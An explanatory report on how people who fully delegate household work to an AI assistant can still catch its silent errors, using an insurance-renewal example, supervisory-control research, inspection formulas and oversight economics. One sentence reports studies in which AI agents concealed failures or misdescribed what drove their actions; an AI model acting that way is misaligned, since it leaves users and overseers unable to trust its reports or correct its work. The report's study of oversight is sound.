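# How People Who Delegate Fully to an AI Assistant Can Still Notice Its Mistakes

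## What a delegating user needs in order to notice a mistake

An AI assistant is software that plans work on a person's behalf, carries it out through websites and other programs, and reports the result. Researchers often call such a system an AI agent. The user (economists say "principal") is the person who hands over the work and answers for the outcome. Under full delegation, the user takes no part in the planning, acting or reporting. Psychologists and engineers have studied how well people monitor automatic machinery since the middle of the twentieth century, and one of their oldest worries also applies to AI assistants. Someone who stops doing a job also stops seeing how it is going, and may lose the knowledge they need to recognize when it has gone wrong.

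### A renewal with reduced cover

Suppose a user hands the household's bills, insurance and travel bookings to an assistant. All goes well for eight months, and the user, who at first read every confirmation, now reads only a short monthly summary. In the ninth month, the home insurance comes up for renewal at a higher price. The assistant finds and accepts a version of the policy that costs slightly less than last year's but no longer covers flood damage. That month's summary includes the line "home insurance renewed, premium down 4 percent", which is true. The new policy document is in a mail folder that the user has not opened since spring.

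To catch this, the user needs an expectation of what should have happened (the house stays insured against flood), evidence of what did happen (the exclusions in the new policy), and an occasion to compare the two while there is still time to change the policy. If any of the three is missing, the error goes unnoticed. A user who knows that the house needs flood cover and has the document still misses the change if nothing prompts them to open it. Another user might read the whole policy every year but pass over the exclusion because they have never thought about floods. A user who expects flood cover and has time to check still can't detect the change if they have only a summary that gives the price.

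This report groups what a user needs into expectation, evidence and occasion, but the research literature divides it differently. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, 2025), the report of an expert seminar in Germany, lists four conditions for effective oversight: access to the relevant facts, the power to change what the system does, self-control, and intentions that fit the role. Expectation and evidence both fall under access to the facts. The power to change things matters only once somebody has noticed that something needs changing. The seminar dealt mainly with appointed overseers, who have training and a mandate. One of its legal contributors pointed out that the EU's AI Act does not require private end-users to oversee the systems they use, so nobody in the household has the job of looking for the missing flood cover.

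The renewal is a silent error, a mistake that produces no warning and looks like finished, correct work. If the bank had declined the payment, the insurer would have written to complain, and the household would have had a visible failure, a mistake that shows itself, as a failed test does in software. Unlike a silent error, a visible failure gives the user evidence and a reason to check, so the user hardly needs an expectation to notice it. A single detection rate (the share of the mistakes present that the checker catches) can therefore mislead, because a user could catch every bounced payment and no reduced policy and still have a respectable average.

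Engineers met this problem long before language models. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, describe a Boeing 747 whose engine was gradually failing. The pilot did not know about the engine while the autopilot was compensating for it. The aircraft then stalled and fell thousands of feet before recovering close to the sea. With AI agents, the report can also be wrong. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite studies in which agents concealed failures or misdescribed what had driven their actions. In the insurance case, an accurate line about the premium was enough to keep the user from noticing the mistake.

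### The user as supervisor

In supervisory control, a person sets goals for an automatic system, watches it and steps in when needed. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, trace the term to an analogy with human staff, who turn a supervisor's general directives into detailed actions and report back a summary. They describe the supervisor's work as a cycle of planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning. In the household, the user decides what insurance the house needs, tells the assistant to renew at a good price, reads the monthly summary, cancels a bad renewal, and then adds flood cover to the standing instructions. A short essay by Sheridan in *Automation* adds a step between monitoring and intervening, in which the supervisor diagnoses what went wrong.

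Full delegation leaves little room for monitoring. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) consider a similar case, in which an agent handles dozens of items an hour in a research leader's correspondence. The agent saves no work if the leader reviews each action, but reviewing only overall patterns is too coarse to protect what matters to the leader. Baum and colleagues conclude that supervision has to happen mainly before and after the work. The user first writes down rules, values and conditions under which the agent must ask, then inspects the results and revises the rules. "Never reduce cover without asking" would have prevented the silent renewal, provided the assistant followed it. But a user writes that rule only after thinking of the danger, and useful revisions depend on the inspection turning something up. The user can therefore check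 for mistakes less often, but still has to notice them.

Monitoring should produce situation awareness, which the engineer Mica Endsley divides into three levels. They are perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. For the renewal, the user would need to see that the new policy excludes flood, understand that the household now carries the risk of its largest likely loss, and anticipate who will pay if the river rises in January. The monthly summary does not provide even the first level. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (2026), a study of incidents with AI coding agents, describes the same compression in software work, where the person sees everything from interpreting the request to carrying out the action as one exchange in a chat window.

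People who no longer do a task themselves are slower and worse at detecting and handling its failures. Laboratory experiments on monitoring have examined this "out-of-the-loop problem" since well before AI agents existed. Kaber and Endsley break it down into lapses of attention, over-trust, loss of situation awareness and decay of the skills needed to take over. For example, a user who renewed their own insurance would have had last year's policy open while comparing quotes, but a user who delegates the renewal no longer makes that comparison.

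Complacency means checking a usually reliable system less than its real error rate warrants, so a user who reads only the summary is not necessarily complacent. If the assistant makes one trivial mistake every ten years, skimming is enough. But when mistakes show no visible sign, the user cannot tell whether eight months without a known mistake were actually free of mistakes.

Automation bias is accepting a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself. It can lead to an omission, as when a user doesn't check for lost insurance cover because the assistant flagged none, or to a wrong action, as when a user agrees to a cheaper policy that the assistant wrongly recommended. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of the experimental literature, found complacency where several tasks compete for a person's attention, as they ordinarily do for people who delegate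 their paperwork. Complacency and automation bias both appeared in experts as well as novices. Practice alone did not cure complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. These findings cast doubt on the standard advice to double-check what an AI system produces, and Mitchell and colleagues complain that this advice rarely comes with the means to follow it.

### Bainbridge's argument

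*Ironies of Automation* (1983), a short paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, is the classic account of why supervision fails. It deals mainly with process plants, with some examples from aircraft.

Designers automate the parts of a job that they know how to automate. The operator is left with an arbitrary set of remaining tasks, along with the new duties of watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires more skill than ordinary running because something is already wrong, but the operator has been getting less practice. An experienced operator brings a plant to a new operating level with a few smooth actions, while one who has spent months watching may make it swing back and forth. That operator then cannot easily tell whether the fault or their own clumsy corrections are causing the swings.

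Knowledge fades without use, as manual skill does. People more easily recall what they use often, and they learn how a process works by acting on it and seeing the result, which classroom teaching does not replace. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Similarly, someone who bought insurance for twenty years before delegating it has some idea what to question in the assistant's summary, while someone who has had an assistant since the age of eighteen may never have read an exclusion clause.

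The operator also loses track of what the process is currently doing. Manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. It took them time to turn the raw readings into predictions and decisions they could keep in mind, so a person called in suddenly has none of these.

Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention on a source where little happens for more than about half an hour. The plant therefore needs alarms, and somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are." The operator is also asked to check the decisions of a computer that was installed because it decides better or faster than the operator does. The operator cannot redo those decisions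 in real time and can only judge, at a more general level, whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task". The paper's last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need operators to step in, may need the largest investment in operator training.

Not all of this applies to a household. Much of the difficulty Bainbridge describes comes from time pressure, and she grants that people without it can be impressive problem solvers. A user who learns about the missing flood cover in a dry month has days to read up on insurance and fix it. If their skills are rusty and they have lost track of the current state, catching up takes an evening. The argument about watching applies almost entirely, because the household's difficulty is learning that there is a problem at all. Bainbridge's remedy for hidden faults was that "automatic systems should fail obviously".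 That remedy doesn't cover an assistant that misjudges what its user wants, because the assistant is working normally by its own measures and has no fault to signal.

Later writers think AI makes matters worse. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) holds that the original warnings still apply and adds five new ironies, among them that people find it hard to understand an AI system and recognise its limits. Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that overseeing AI agents wears down the abilities that overseeing requires. To the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, they reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions for the user to authorise. That difference explains why adapting could be harder. Finding out how much ability people lose, and how quickly, requires measurement, and Bainbridge's paper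 gives no rate.

### Four kinds of knowledge

Designers can supply evidence in several forms. A trace shows the user the assistant's actions step by step. An audit trail is a record of actions that the surrounding system makes and stores for later inspection. A handover summary describes finished work and open matters for the person who takes over or returns. Designers can also supply occasions. A permission prompt asks the user to approve one action before the assistant takes it, and a check-in is a planned moment during the work when the assistant shows its state or a decision. The expectation is harder for designers to supply because it depends on what the user knows. It requires four kinds of knowledge, each of which a user can lose separately.

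Knowledge of the subject means knowing how insurance works, including that policies have exclusions and that a lower premium often means less cover. Many people delegate so that they don't need to know this. They manage without it when they hire an accountant or a broker, but may still need it when they delegate to an AI. Baum and colleagues argue that delegation to people relies on something AI agents lack. A human subordinate learns the purposes behind a task through professional training and shared experience, and a manager can ask whether they understand why the task matters. This probably overstates the gap for current assistants, which can discuss flood cover sensibly if somebody raises it, but in the example nobody did.

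Knowing the current state of the work means knowing which policy is in force, what it covers and when it ends. This is the household equivalent of the picture that plant operators built up before a shift. It goes out of date within months, but a good record could restore it when needed. The user would then need to know only that the record exists and when to open it.

Knowing the assistant's habits means knowing, for example, that it gives price a lot of weight and mentions savings before exclusions. Sheridan and Hennessy point out that "trust" can refer to two things, whether a supervisor can predict what the system will do and whether the result is desirable. A user who can predict that the assistant will favour price knows where to look for mistakes, even if they dislike that preference. Sheridan and Hennessy add that people act on how trustworthy a system seems, whatever its actual record.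 Errors that go unnoticed leave that impression uncorrected. An update may also change the habits the user had learned.

To notice a mistake, users need to know what they want, and it seems that no record or second checker could replace that knowledge. Whether the renewal was a mistake depends on what the household wanted. One on the fourth floor, far from any river, might have gladly chosen the cheaper policy. Baum and colleagues distinguish the reasons close to an action, such as renewing on time and at a good price, from the more distant plans and values the action should serve, such as not being ruined by a flood. Because an assistant can act on the close reasons perfectly and still fail the distant ones, the researchers want users to state the distant ones in advance. Users may not be able to, because people often find out what they want from insurance by comparing two policies and feeling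 uneasy about one, and full delegation also removes that comparison.

Which of the four kinds of knowledge a user can do without is therefore an empirical question. The answer depends on how many silent errors people catch after each kind has faded, and on how far a record, a well-timed question or an independent check can make up for the loss.

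## Mathematical models of how often to check and how much to know

Engineers and economists have modeled how much a person should check, given how much effort a check takes and how much harm a missed mistake causes. Their models provide a standard to compare with how much people actually check, and help answer whether a user who knows less can make up for it by checking more often.

### Watching something that changes at a known speed

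The oldest of these models, which the psychologist John Senders set out in 1964, is about how often a person needs to look at dials. Senders, Elkind and colleagues restated and tested it for NASA in *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (1966). A person can read only one dial at a time and has to sample them in turn. Senders borrowed a theorem from communications engineering: if a signal contains no fluctuation faster than W cycles per second, 2W readings a second are enough to reconstruct all of it. A needle that takes at least ten seconds to swing out and back therefore needs a look every five seconds.

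The length of each look depends on how exactly the observer has to read the dial. If A is the typical size of the needle's swings and E the reading error the observer can tolerate, the share of the observer's time that one dial takes up is

2W × (K log₂(A/E) + C)

where K is the time a person needs to take in one bit of information and C is a fixed time for moving the eyes and settling on the dial. If the shares of all the dials add up to more than one, a single person cannot keep up with them.

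Senders and colleagues asked five high-school students to watch six dials that moved at different speeds and press a switch whenever a needle passed a limit. Each look took roughly 0.4 seconds, so the task needed nearly all of an observer's capacity. The students looked more often at the faster dials, broadly as the theory predicts, but the differences between dials were smaller than predicted. In one version of the experiment, they looked at the fastest dial about 0.79 times per second and the slowest 0.20 times, while the theory calls for 0.96 and 0.06.

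The researchers offer forgetting as one explanation. An observer who read the slow dial some time ago becomes unsure what it showed, even if the needle has not moved since. People can therefore need to look again either because something has changed or because they have forgotten what they saw. An insurance policy may stay the same for a year, but a user who last read it in spring still has to reread it to know what it covers.

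Most people who watch a dial only want to know whether it has passed a limit, and for them the right moment for the next look depends on the last reading. Senders and colleagues derive a rule for this case. Let Y be the last reading, measured from the signal's average, σ the signal's standard deviation, and ρ the correlation between a reading now and one taken later, which shrinks as time passes. The observer can wait until

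ρY + nσ√(1 − ρ²) = L

where L is the limit and n sets how small a risk of overshooting the observer accepts. The first term is the best guess at the later reading, and the second is a margin for how far off the guess could be.

Suppose a household account drifts around its usual balance, and the correlation between balances t days apart is e^(−t/10). The user wants to know when the balance has dropped more than two standard deviations below its usual level, and accepts a 1 percent risk that it will be past that limit at the next look. If the balance was at its usual level at the last look, the user can wait 6.7 days before looking again. If it was already halfway to the limit, the user can wait only 1.3 days.

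Knowing how a process works can reduce how often a person needs to look at it. In another of the experiments, one needle largely followed another, with a correlation of 0.9, so anyone aware of the link could have learned much about one dial from the other. Only one of the five students noticed the link. As a group, the students spent about 7 percent less time looking at the pair than they would have spent on two unrelated dials, a difference that Senders and colleagues found hard to interpret.

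This theory fits an AI assistant's silent errors badly. A needle on a dial drifts gradually, but flood cover can end overnight, and the sampling theorem gives no finite rate for capturing a sudden jump exactly. The theory is also meant for observers close to their peak load. Senders and colleagues set the underloaded observer aside as harder to analyze and, for many practical purposes, less important. Someone who gets one summary a month from an assistant is an extremely underloaded observer.

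### When a look is worth its cost

In Sheridan's 1970 model, a supervisor incurs a penalty for each look at the readings. After each look, the supervisor resets the controls using the best information available, then decides how long to wait before looking again. Before looking, the supervisor calculates how much each possible reading would improve the control settings and averages these improvements. Another look is worthwhile once the average improvement exceeds the penalty.

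A second check adds nothing if nothing can have changed since the first. Checking is also of little use when a process changes so fast that a reading is out of date before the supervisor has acted on it. Regular checking is most useful between these extremes, when the last reading is still a fair guide but is becoming less accurate.

*Supervisory sampling and control* reports an experiment on a task of this kind. Participants predicted a randomly fluctuating signal, and their score combined a penalty for the samples they took with the squared error of their predictions. They departed from the best strategy in several consistent ways, so the formula for the best interval would have predicted their behavior poorly.

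A model of the best checking rate can still serve as a standard, and the psychologist Neville Moray argued that researchers need one to study complacency. A person who checks at the best rate will still miss things that happen between checks, so a missed failure proves complacency only if the person was checking less often than that. By the same standard, people can also check too often.

### An inspection formula for silent errors

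An assistant's mistakes usually appear at unpredictable times and remain until someone finds them. A simple inspection model describes this case. The user checks the work every T days, and each check takes c minutes. Mistakes occur at random, on average λ per day, and each causes h minutes of trouble per day until the user notices it. Each check catches a given mistake with probability d.

On average an error arises halfway between two checks, so it has lasted T/2 days when the first check comes. Each check that misses it adds another T days, and the average number of misses before a catch is 1/d − 1. The error therefore stays unnoticed for T/2 + T(1/d − 1) days, or T(1/d − 1/2). Adding the cost of the checks to the cost of the unnoticed errors gives a daily total of

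c/T + λhT(1/d − 1/2)

The first term falls as checks become rarer and the second rises. The total is lowest where the two are equal, at

T* = √(c / (λh(1/d − 1/2)))

Suppose a check takes 10 minutes, the assistant makes one error every ten days (λ = 0.1), and an unnoticed error causes an hour of trouble a day. The best result the user can get then depends on d, which depends largely on what the user knows.

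| Chance that a check catches the error (d) | Best interval between checks | Average time an error goes unnoticed | Total cost per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 days | 0.9 days | 11 minutes |
| 0.5 | 1.05 days | 1.6 days | 19 minutes |
| 0.1 | 0.4 days | 4.0 days | 48 minutes |

A user who catches only half of the errors at each check should check nearly twice as often, and still ends up 73 percent worse off than one who catches them all. Checking twice or half as often as the formula recommends leaves a user only 25 percent worse off. In this model, learning what to look for therefore helps more than perfecting the schedule.

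The formula also limits how much time that learning is worth. Going from d = 0.5 to d = 1 saves 8 minutes a day, or about 49 hours a year, so a user who would need more time than that to keep up the knowledge should let it lapse. If the assistant made a hundred times fewer errors, the best interval between checks for the fully informed user would grow tenfold to 18 days, and the knowledge would save only about 5 hours a year. An error would then go unnoticed for nine days on average, which is not complacency by Moray's standard, though it may look like neglect.

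This analysis takes d as given, but estimating it requires experiments in which people check work containing known errors. A real person's d is also unlikely to stay constant. If checks are frequent and almost never find anything, attention may slacken, so that shortening the interval makes each check less effective. The model does not account for boredom or for any difference between a user's first check and their hundredth.

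### Errors that the same person misses every time

The derivation assumes that each check has the same probability d of catching an error, even one that earlier checks missed. This is reasonable if the user missed the error because they were tired or in a hurry, but wrong if they missed it because they don't know what an exclusion clause is, since they still won't know at the next check.

Suppose half of the assistant's errors are late payments, which the user always spots at the next check, and half are weakened contracts, which the user never spots. A tester who planted fresh errors of both kinds would report a detection rate of 50 percent, as for the user in the table's second row. Suppose also that a weakened contract comes to light by itself after thirty days on average, perhaps when a company refuses a claim. The daily cost is then

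c/T + λhT/4 + 30λh/2

The last term comes to 90 minutes a day and does not depend on T, so even hourly checks would not reduce it. The best interval for catching the late payments alone is 2.6 days, which brings the total to about 98 minutes a day, compared with 19 for the user who misses errors at random. Frequent checking can make up for lapses of attention but not for missing knowledge. To reduce the last term, the user would have to learn about contracts or bring in a checker who already understands them.

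This user will also think the assistant is twice as reliable as it is, because their checks find one error every twenty days when the true rate is one every ten. If they use that record to decide how often to check, the interval of 2.6 days will seem sensible to them.

Assuming a constant daily harm h is another simplification. A payment to the wrong account does most of its damage at once, and a check the next day may come too late to recover the money. Missing flood cover costs nothing until there is a flood, when it could cost a great deal. The household could use an average, but only if the user has thought of floods. With a 1-in-200 chance of a flood each year and likely damage of $80,000, the missing cover costs about $1.10 a day.

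### Formal and real authority

Economists have many models in which one party monitors another, and the inspection formula is one of them. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, point out that in these models both parties know in advance which actions are wrong, such as cheating on taxes or embezzling company money. Aghion and Tirole study decisions for which nobody knows at the outset which option is good, which is closer to choosing an insurance policy.

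"Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" separates the right to decide, called formal authority, from effective control over decisions, called real authority. In its model, a principal and an agent face several projects that look alike until somebody studies them, and some would be very bad. The principal has probability E of learning what the projects are worth, and the agent has probability e. Each can raise that probability by putting in more effort. The principal's best project is worth B to the principal. The agent's favorite is worth αB to the principal on average, where α lies between 0 and 1 and measures how well their interests agree.

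An informed principal simply picks the best project. An uninformed one accepts whatever an informed agent proposes, because αB is better than nothing and overruling the agent blindly might mean picking a disaster. The principal's expected payoff is

EB + (1 − E)eαB − the cost of learning

With probability (1 − E)e, the agent effectively makes the decision, although the principal keeps the full right to overrule it. The user with the reduced insurance policy is in the principal's position here.

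In Aghion and Tirole's model, a small increase in the principal's chance of being informed is worth (1 − αe)B per unit of probability, and the principal should keep learning until the extra effort outweighs that gain. If the agent knows the answer half the time and the agent's favorite project is worth half as much as the best one (e = α = 0.5), the gain is 0.75B. With e = 0.95 and α = 0.9, it drops to about 0.15B. The better the assistant, the less reason the user has to study the matter, and the more often the assistant's choice goes through. Aghion and Tirole show that overload and urgency have the same effect. A principal with many subordinates learns less about each one's work, and a principal with little time investigates briefly or, if α is high enough, not at all.

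Part of Aghion and Tirole's argument does not carry over to AI. They find that a principal's ignorance has an advantage, because subordinates put less effort into finding good projects when they expect to be overruled. Overloading managers so that they can't interfere much can even benefit a company. An AI assistant has no obvious equivalent of this discouragement, so a user gains little from staying ignorant except the time saved.

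They also describe an arrangement that suits a household well. The agent acts without asking, and the principal reviews the result afterwards, reversing it only if the loss is larger than the cost of reversing. For the insurance, that could mean reading the new policy during the period in which the insurer allows cancellation. This works only if the principal can recognize the loss. Aghion and Tirole distinguish "hard" information, which the other party can verify at no cost, from "soft" information, which amounts to a suggestion. A policy document is hard information only to a reader who understands exclusions. To anyone else, it is no more informative than the assistant's assurance that the policy is fine.

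The principal in the model knows when they are uninformed and has a fair idea of α. But a user who has read an accurate summary may mistakenly believe they are informed, and so see no reason to investigate. The equations do not account for this belief.

### Patrols and alarms

Users can also rely on other people to notice some of the assistant's mistakes. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) compare two ways the US Congress can oversee government agencies whose work it mostly does not see. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress looks for problems itself. Lecture notes on the paper from MIT OpenCourseWare list reading documents, commissioning scientific studies, making field observations and holding hearings as examples, all of them costly. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress sets up procedures for citizens and interest groups to watch the agencies and complain.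 McCubbins and Schwartz argue that fire alarms are more efficient for Congress, and that a legislature that seldom patrols has not necessarily abandoned its duty.

The inspection formula gives an estimate of how much time alarms could save. If other people immediately report three quarters of the assistant's errors, the user has only a quarter left to find. For a user who catches every error at each check, the best interval between checks then doubles to 3.7 days, and the time lost per day halves to about 5.5 minutes. A household has many potential alarms, such as a bank that declines a payment or a hotel that has no record of the booking.

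An alarm has to reach the person who can act on it. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) presents a formal model in which the usable information Congress receives depends on factors such as how hard it is for an outsider to raise the alarm. Congress sets many of these factors when it writes the law. Users of an AI assistant also set them, often without noticing. For example, someone who lets the assistant handle both the bills and the mailbox sends every complaint about the assistant's work to the assistant. Giving the bank and the insurer a separate address that only the user reads would take almost no effort and would let their complaints reach the user.

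A contact address doesn't help with an error that nobody else has a reason to report. Alarms come from people who suffer from a mistake or at least run into it. When a household loses its flood cover, the only people harmed are the ones who delegated the job. The insurer is content because it sold the policy the assistant asked for, and the neighbors don't know what it covers. *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk* argues that government has a related weakness: oversight by low-effort alarms makes regulators' decisions biased and inconsistent when the signals are coarse compared with the complexity of what they regulate. A user who revises the assistant's instructions only after complaints could similarly end up with ever stricter rules about late payments and none about what the insurance covers.

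According to Brookings' *A Congressional Oversight Office*, Congress has largely given up patrols, its routine, forward-looking oversight, as polarization has grown in recent years, and so risks losing power to the executive branch. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, it would keep its formal authority but lose its real authority. It probably makes sense for a household to rely on alarms for bounced payments and lost bookings, and to use its few patrols on contracts and insurance, where a mistake would hurt only the household.

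## Laboratory experiments on people monitoring machines

Users can't easily tell what share of an assistant's mistakes they catch, because they never learn how many they missed. Researchers can measure this in a laboratory by deciding when a machine will fail and counting how many of the failures people notice. Most of these experiments grew out of aviation and process control, so the participants watched gauges and moving symbols, but the experiments are the longest record of how people's attention and understanding change when a machine takes over a task.

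### Doing a task before watching it

*The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems* (Kessel and Wickens, 1982) examines whether people monitor a system better if they have controlled it by hand. Eighteen participants either steered a symbol on a screen or watched an automatic system steer it, and had to notice when the controls began to behave differently. *The Internal Model*, an earlier conference paper by Kessel and Wickens with the same design, describes the procedure in more detail.

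The participants were male students who came in on six consecutive days. A target moved around the screen, and either the student or a simulated autopilot kept a cursor on it. About five times in each 2.5-minute trial, the researchers changed how the cursor responded, which made it harder to keep steady. Students pulled a trigger when they noticed a change. If they had not reacted after six seconds, the cursor gradually returned to normal.

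The students who steered noticed the changes faster and more accurately than those who watched. After three days, some of the students who had been steering switched to watching, and they detected more changes than students who had watched from the start. Three days of watching gave no measurable advantage to students who kept watching. Those who switched from watching to steering had a small advantage at first, but it was gone by the second day.

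The researchers had suspected that people who steer notice a change partly through their hands, because they feel their own corrections becoming larger. *Is Something Wrong* (Gawron, 2019), a review of research on failure detection, describes how they tested this with a joystick that offered no resistance. To their surprise, people detected failures as well as before. Feeling in the hand also could not explain the benefit to former steerers, who were no longer holding the controls. They seem to have learned how the system normally behaves and kept that knowledge when they became monitors.

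This supports the idea that someone who has bought insurance for years will be better at supervising an assistant that buys it. But the students began monitoring right after they stopped steering, so the experiment doesn't show whether the advantage lasts through months without practice.

Earlier research had suggested the opposite. Gawron describes a 1977 experiment in which Ephrath and Curry had 15 professional pilots land a simulated aircraft with no outside visibility. The pilots took longer to detect failures on an axis they were flying by hand, and those were the only failures they missed. Gawron suggests that the findings differ because landing an aircraft takes far more attention than following a target on a screen. The engineer William Rouse had similarly proposed in 1981 that controlling a system helps people notice failures if it gives them useful clues and leaves them enough attention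 to use them.

If Rouse is right, delegation can sometimes make people better at noticing mistakes, provided they spend some of the time they save on reading. A person who does all their own paperwork late at night may overlook an exclusion that they would have seen if an assistant had prepared the papers and they had spent the time reading them.

### Steady reliability and other things to do

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people miss failures. Across two experiments, 40 participants worked on a simple flight simulation. They kept a symbol centered and managed the fuel by hand, while an automatic system monitored the engine gauges and corrected malfunctions. They also had to catch any malfunction the system missed.

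Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, give the details for 24 participants. Each ten-minute block had 16 malfunctions. In one group, the automation caught 14 of the 16 in every block for half of the participants and 9 in every block for the other half. In a second group, it alternated between catching 14 and 9 from block to block. A malfunction that nobody caught disappeared after ten seconds.

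The two groups did not differ significantly in the first block, but in each of the next eleven, the people whose automation varied in reliability caught more of its misses. Their detection rate rose above 80 percent after the fourth block, while the rate in the constant-reliability group stayed low. Within that group, it made no significant difference whether the automation missed two malfunctions per block or seven. People seem to have checked less because the automation's reliability stayed constant, whether it was high or low.

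At the end, the researchers switched the automation off for twenty minutes. The group whose automation had kept a constant level of reliability then detected more malfunctions than before, but still fewer than the other group.

Parasuraman and colleagues also had people watch the gauges with nothing else to do. These participants detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. The participants who had other tasks as well could therefore recognize a malfunction, but weren't looking at the right gauge while it lasted.

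It is less clear that the participants were wrong not to look. The researchers had warned them that the automation was imperfect and told them to catch what it missed, but had also told them to focus on steering and fuel, so some of what looks like complacency may have been obedience. Moray's standard compares people with the best possible checking rate. To apply it, researchers would need to know how serious a missed malfunction was relative to a badly steered aircraft, which the experiment didn't specify. The experiment does show that people given the same instructions checked very differently depending on the pattern of failures they had seen.

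Experience seems to help somewhat. Gawron cites a 1996 summary in which participants with two other tasks detected 70 percent of engine malfunctions when they monitored the engines themselves, but fewer than 40 percent when they supervised an automatic monitor. Pilots supervising the automatic monitor detected fewer than 60 percent.

Using an AI assistant is much more like the multi-task experiment than the one where people only had gauges to watch. An assistant whose reliability visibly varied might keep its user more alert, but few people would want one.

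### Attention over time

The half-hour limit on attention that Bainbridge cited is an example of the vigilance decrement, in which people get worse at watching for rare events the longer they do it. In the 1940s, Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a pointer moving around a dial for two hours and report when it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Gawron notes that people in vigilance experiments do better when signals are frequent, strong and long-lasting, and when the experimenter plays loud noise or threatens them with electric shocks.

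Good automation fails much more rarely than the system in the complacency experiments. In 1996, Molloy and Parasuraman therefore tested how well people detect a single failure, which came either early or late in a half-hour session. People who had several tasks to do were less likely to catch the failure when it came late. Because each participant provides only one result, an experiment like this needs many participants to measure the detection rate precisely. But the participants' state of mind is closer to that of a user who has seen nothing go wrong for months.

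The vigilance decrement probably matters little to someone who reads a monthly summary in two minutes, but it could matter more to someone who reads several hundred steps of a trace or approves permission prompts all afternoon.

### Failures that are hard to see

How often people notice a failure also depends on what it looks like. Gawron describes a 1968 simulator study in which the autopilot failed during the final approach. Pilots missed 5 of 216 failures in which the autopilot drifted slowly away from the correct setting, and 39 of 216 in which it stopped controlling the aircraft without pushing it in any direction. Without a warning light, they took an average of 15.7 seconds to notice that the autopilot had stopped, compared with 7.2 seconds for the drift. A warning light reduced the number of misses.

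In a later study that Gawron reviews, 24 pilots dealt with faults ranging from obvious to well hidden. They reacted to a sudden roll in 1 to 5 seconds, but took between 13 seconds and more than four minutes to react when the instrument showing the aircraft's attitude drifted slowly. The slow drift is closer to a silent error, because the pilot must notice that the instrument is wrong while its reading still looks plausible.

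In a separate experiment, Parasuraman and colleagues planted small slips in automation that otherwise worked. They automated one of the three flight tasks for each of three groups of six people, and later asked which slips they had noticed. People reported half of the slow drifts in steering and 40 percent of the delayed reactions to gauge readings, but only a quarter of the times the automation switched off a fuel pump late. Fuel management was the most complicated task, with several tanks and pumps to track, and someone could see a pump running without realizing that it should have stopped.

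In all these cases, the evidence was at least on the screen, unlike the flood exclusion that the household's monthly summary left out.

### Who makes the decision

People who watch a machine might lose track of a situation because they look at it less, or because they look without thinking about what they see. Endsley and Kiris (1995) tried to distinguish these explanations with a car navigation task. Participants made navigation decisions, sometimes with help from an expert system, a program that recommends decisions by applying stored rules.

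The experiment compared five levels of control. At the first, people decided without help. At the second, an expert system gave advice but people made the choice. At the third, the system selected an option and carried it out if the person agreed. At the fourth, it went ahead unless the person objected. At the fifth, it decided and acted alone. After people had worked at one of these levels for a while, the system failed and they had to decide for themselves.

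People who had worked with more automation then took longer to decide, and the delay was longest after full automation. They also had lower situation awareness. They understood less well what the information meant, but could still report the basic facts about as well as people who had been deciding for themselves. They did not report a significantly different workload, so overload or underload is an unlikely explanation.

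Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from active to passive processing. A person choosing a route has to work out what a traffic report implies for each option, whereas a person watching the system choose can read the same report without doing so. They inferred this cause from two measures that worsened together. Some of the delay may also have come from surprise, or from the time people needed to accept that the system was no longer available. Still, passive processing fits the insurance example well. A user could read that the new policy excludes flood damage and forget it a minute later because they never had to decide whether that was acceptable.

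An experiment with ship controls tested active involvement more directly. As Gawron reports, Kerstholt and Passenier (2000) gave 30 maritime students one of two systems for diagnosing faults. One required the student to enter readings from the affected parts of the ship before it gave advice. The other diagnosed the fault automatically. Both gave the same advice, yet students with the automatic system took more incorrect actions. When the researchers removed both systems, the students who had entered readings diagnosed faults in a more structured way.

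The advice was identical, so its quality cannot explain the difference. The students who entered readings had to look at the parts involved and had some idea of which facts the diagnosis depended on. Before comparing home insurance policies, an assistant could involve the user in a similar way by asking which risks the policy must cover.

In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and Kaber studied which parts of a task people can most safely hand over to a computer. They divided a control task into monitoring the displays, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. Thirty people worked with different combinations of human and computer control, and the automation failed several times.

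Having a computer carry out decisions improved performance most while everything worked, but made it harder for people to recover when the automation failed. Having a person and a computer generate options together worked worse than leaving the task to either one alone. When the computer selected the option, people had a lower workload and higher situation awareness, but overall performance improved only slightly.

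The last result appears to contradict the navigation experiment, where people understood less when the system decided for them. One possible explanation is that participants in the control task had no other job. When the computer made the decisions, they could study the display, whereas someone with email to answer would probably do that instead. The tasks also differed in other ways, and neither experiment tested this explanation.

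The finding about carrying out decisions may not apply well to office work. In a fast control task, people have to act quickly and keep a feel for how the system responds, but a user who hasn't renewed an insurance policy online for a year can probably still fill in the form. Doing so might occasionally make them notice a checkbox for flood cover, but most of what they need to understand comes up when they compare the options.

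### The dispute over levels of automation

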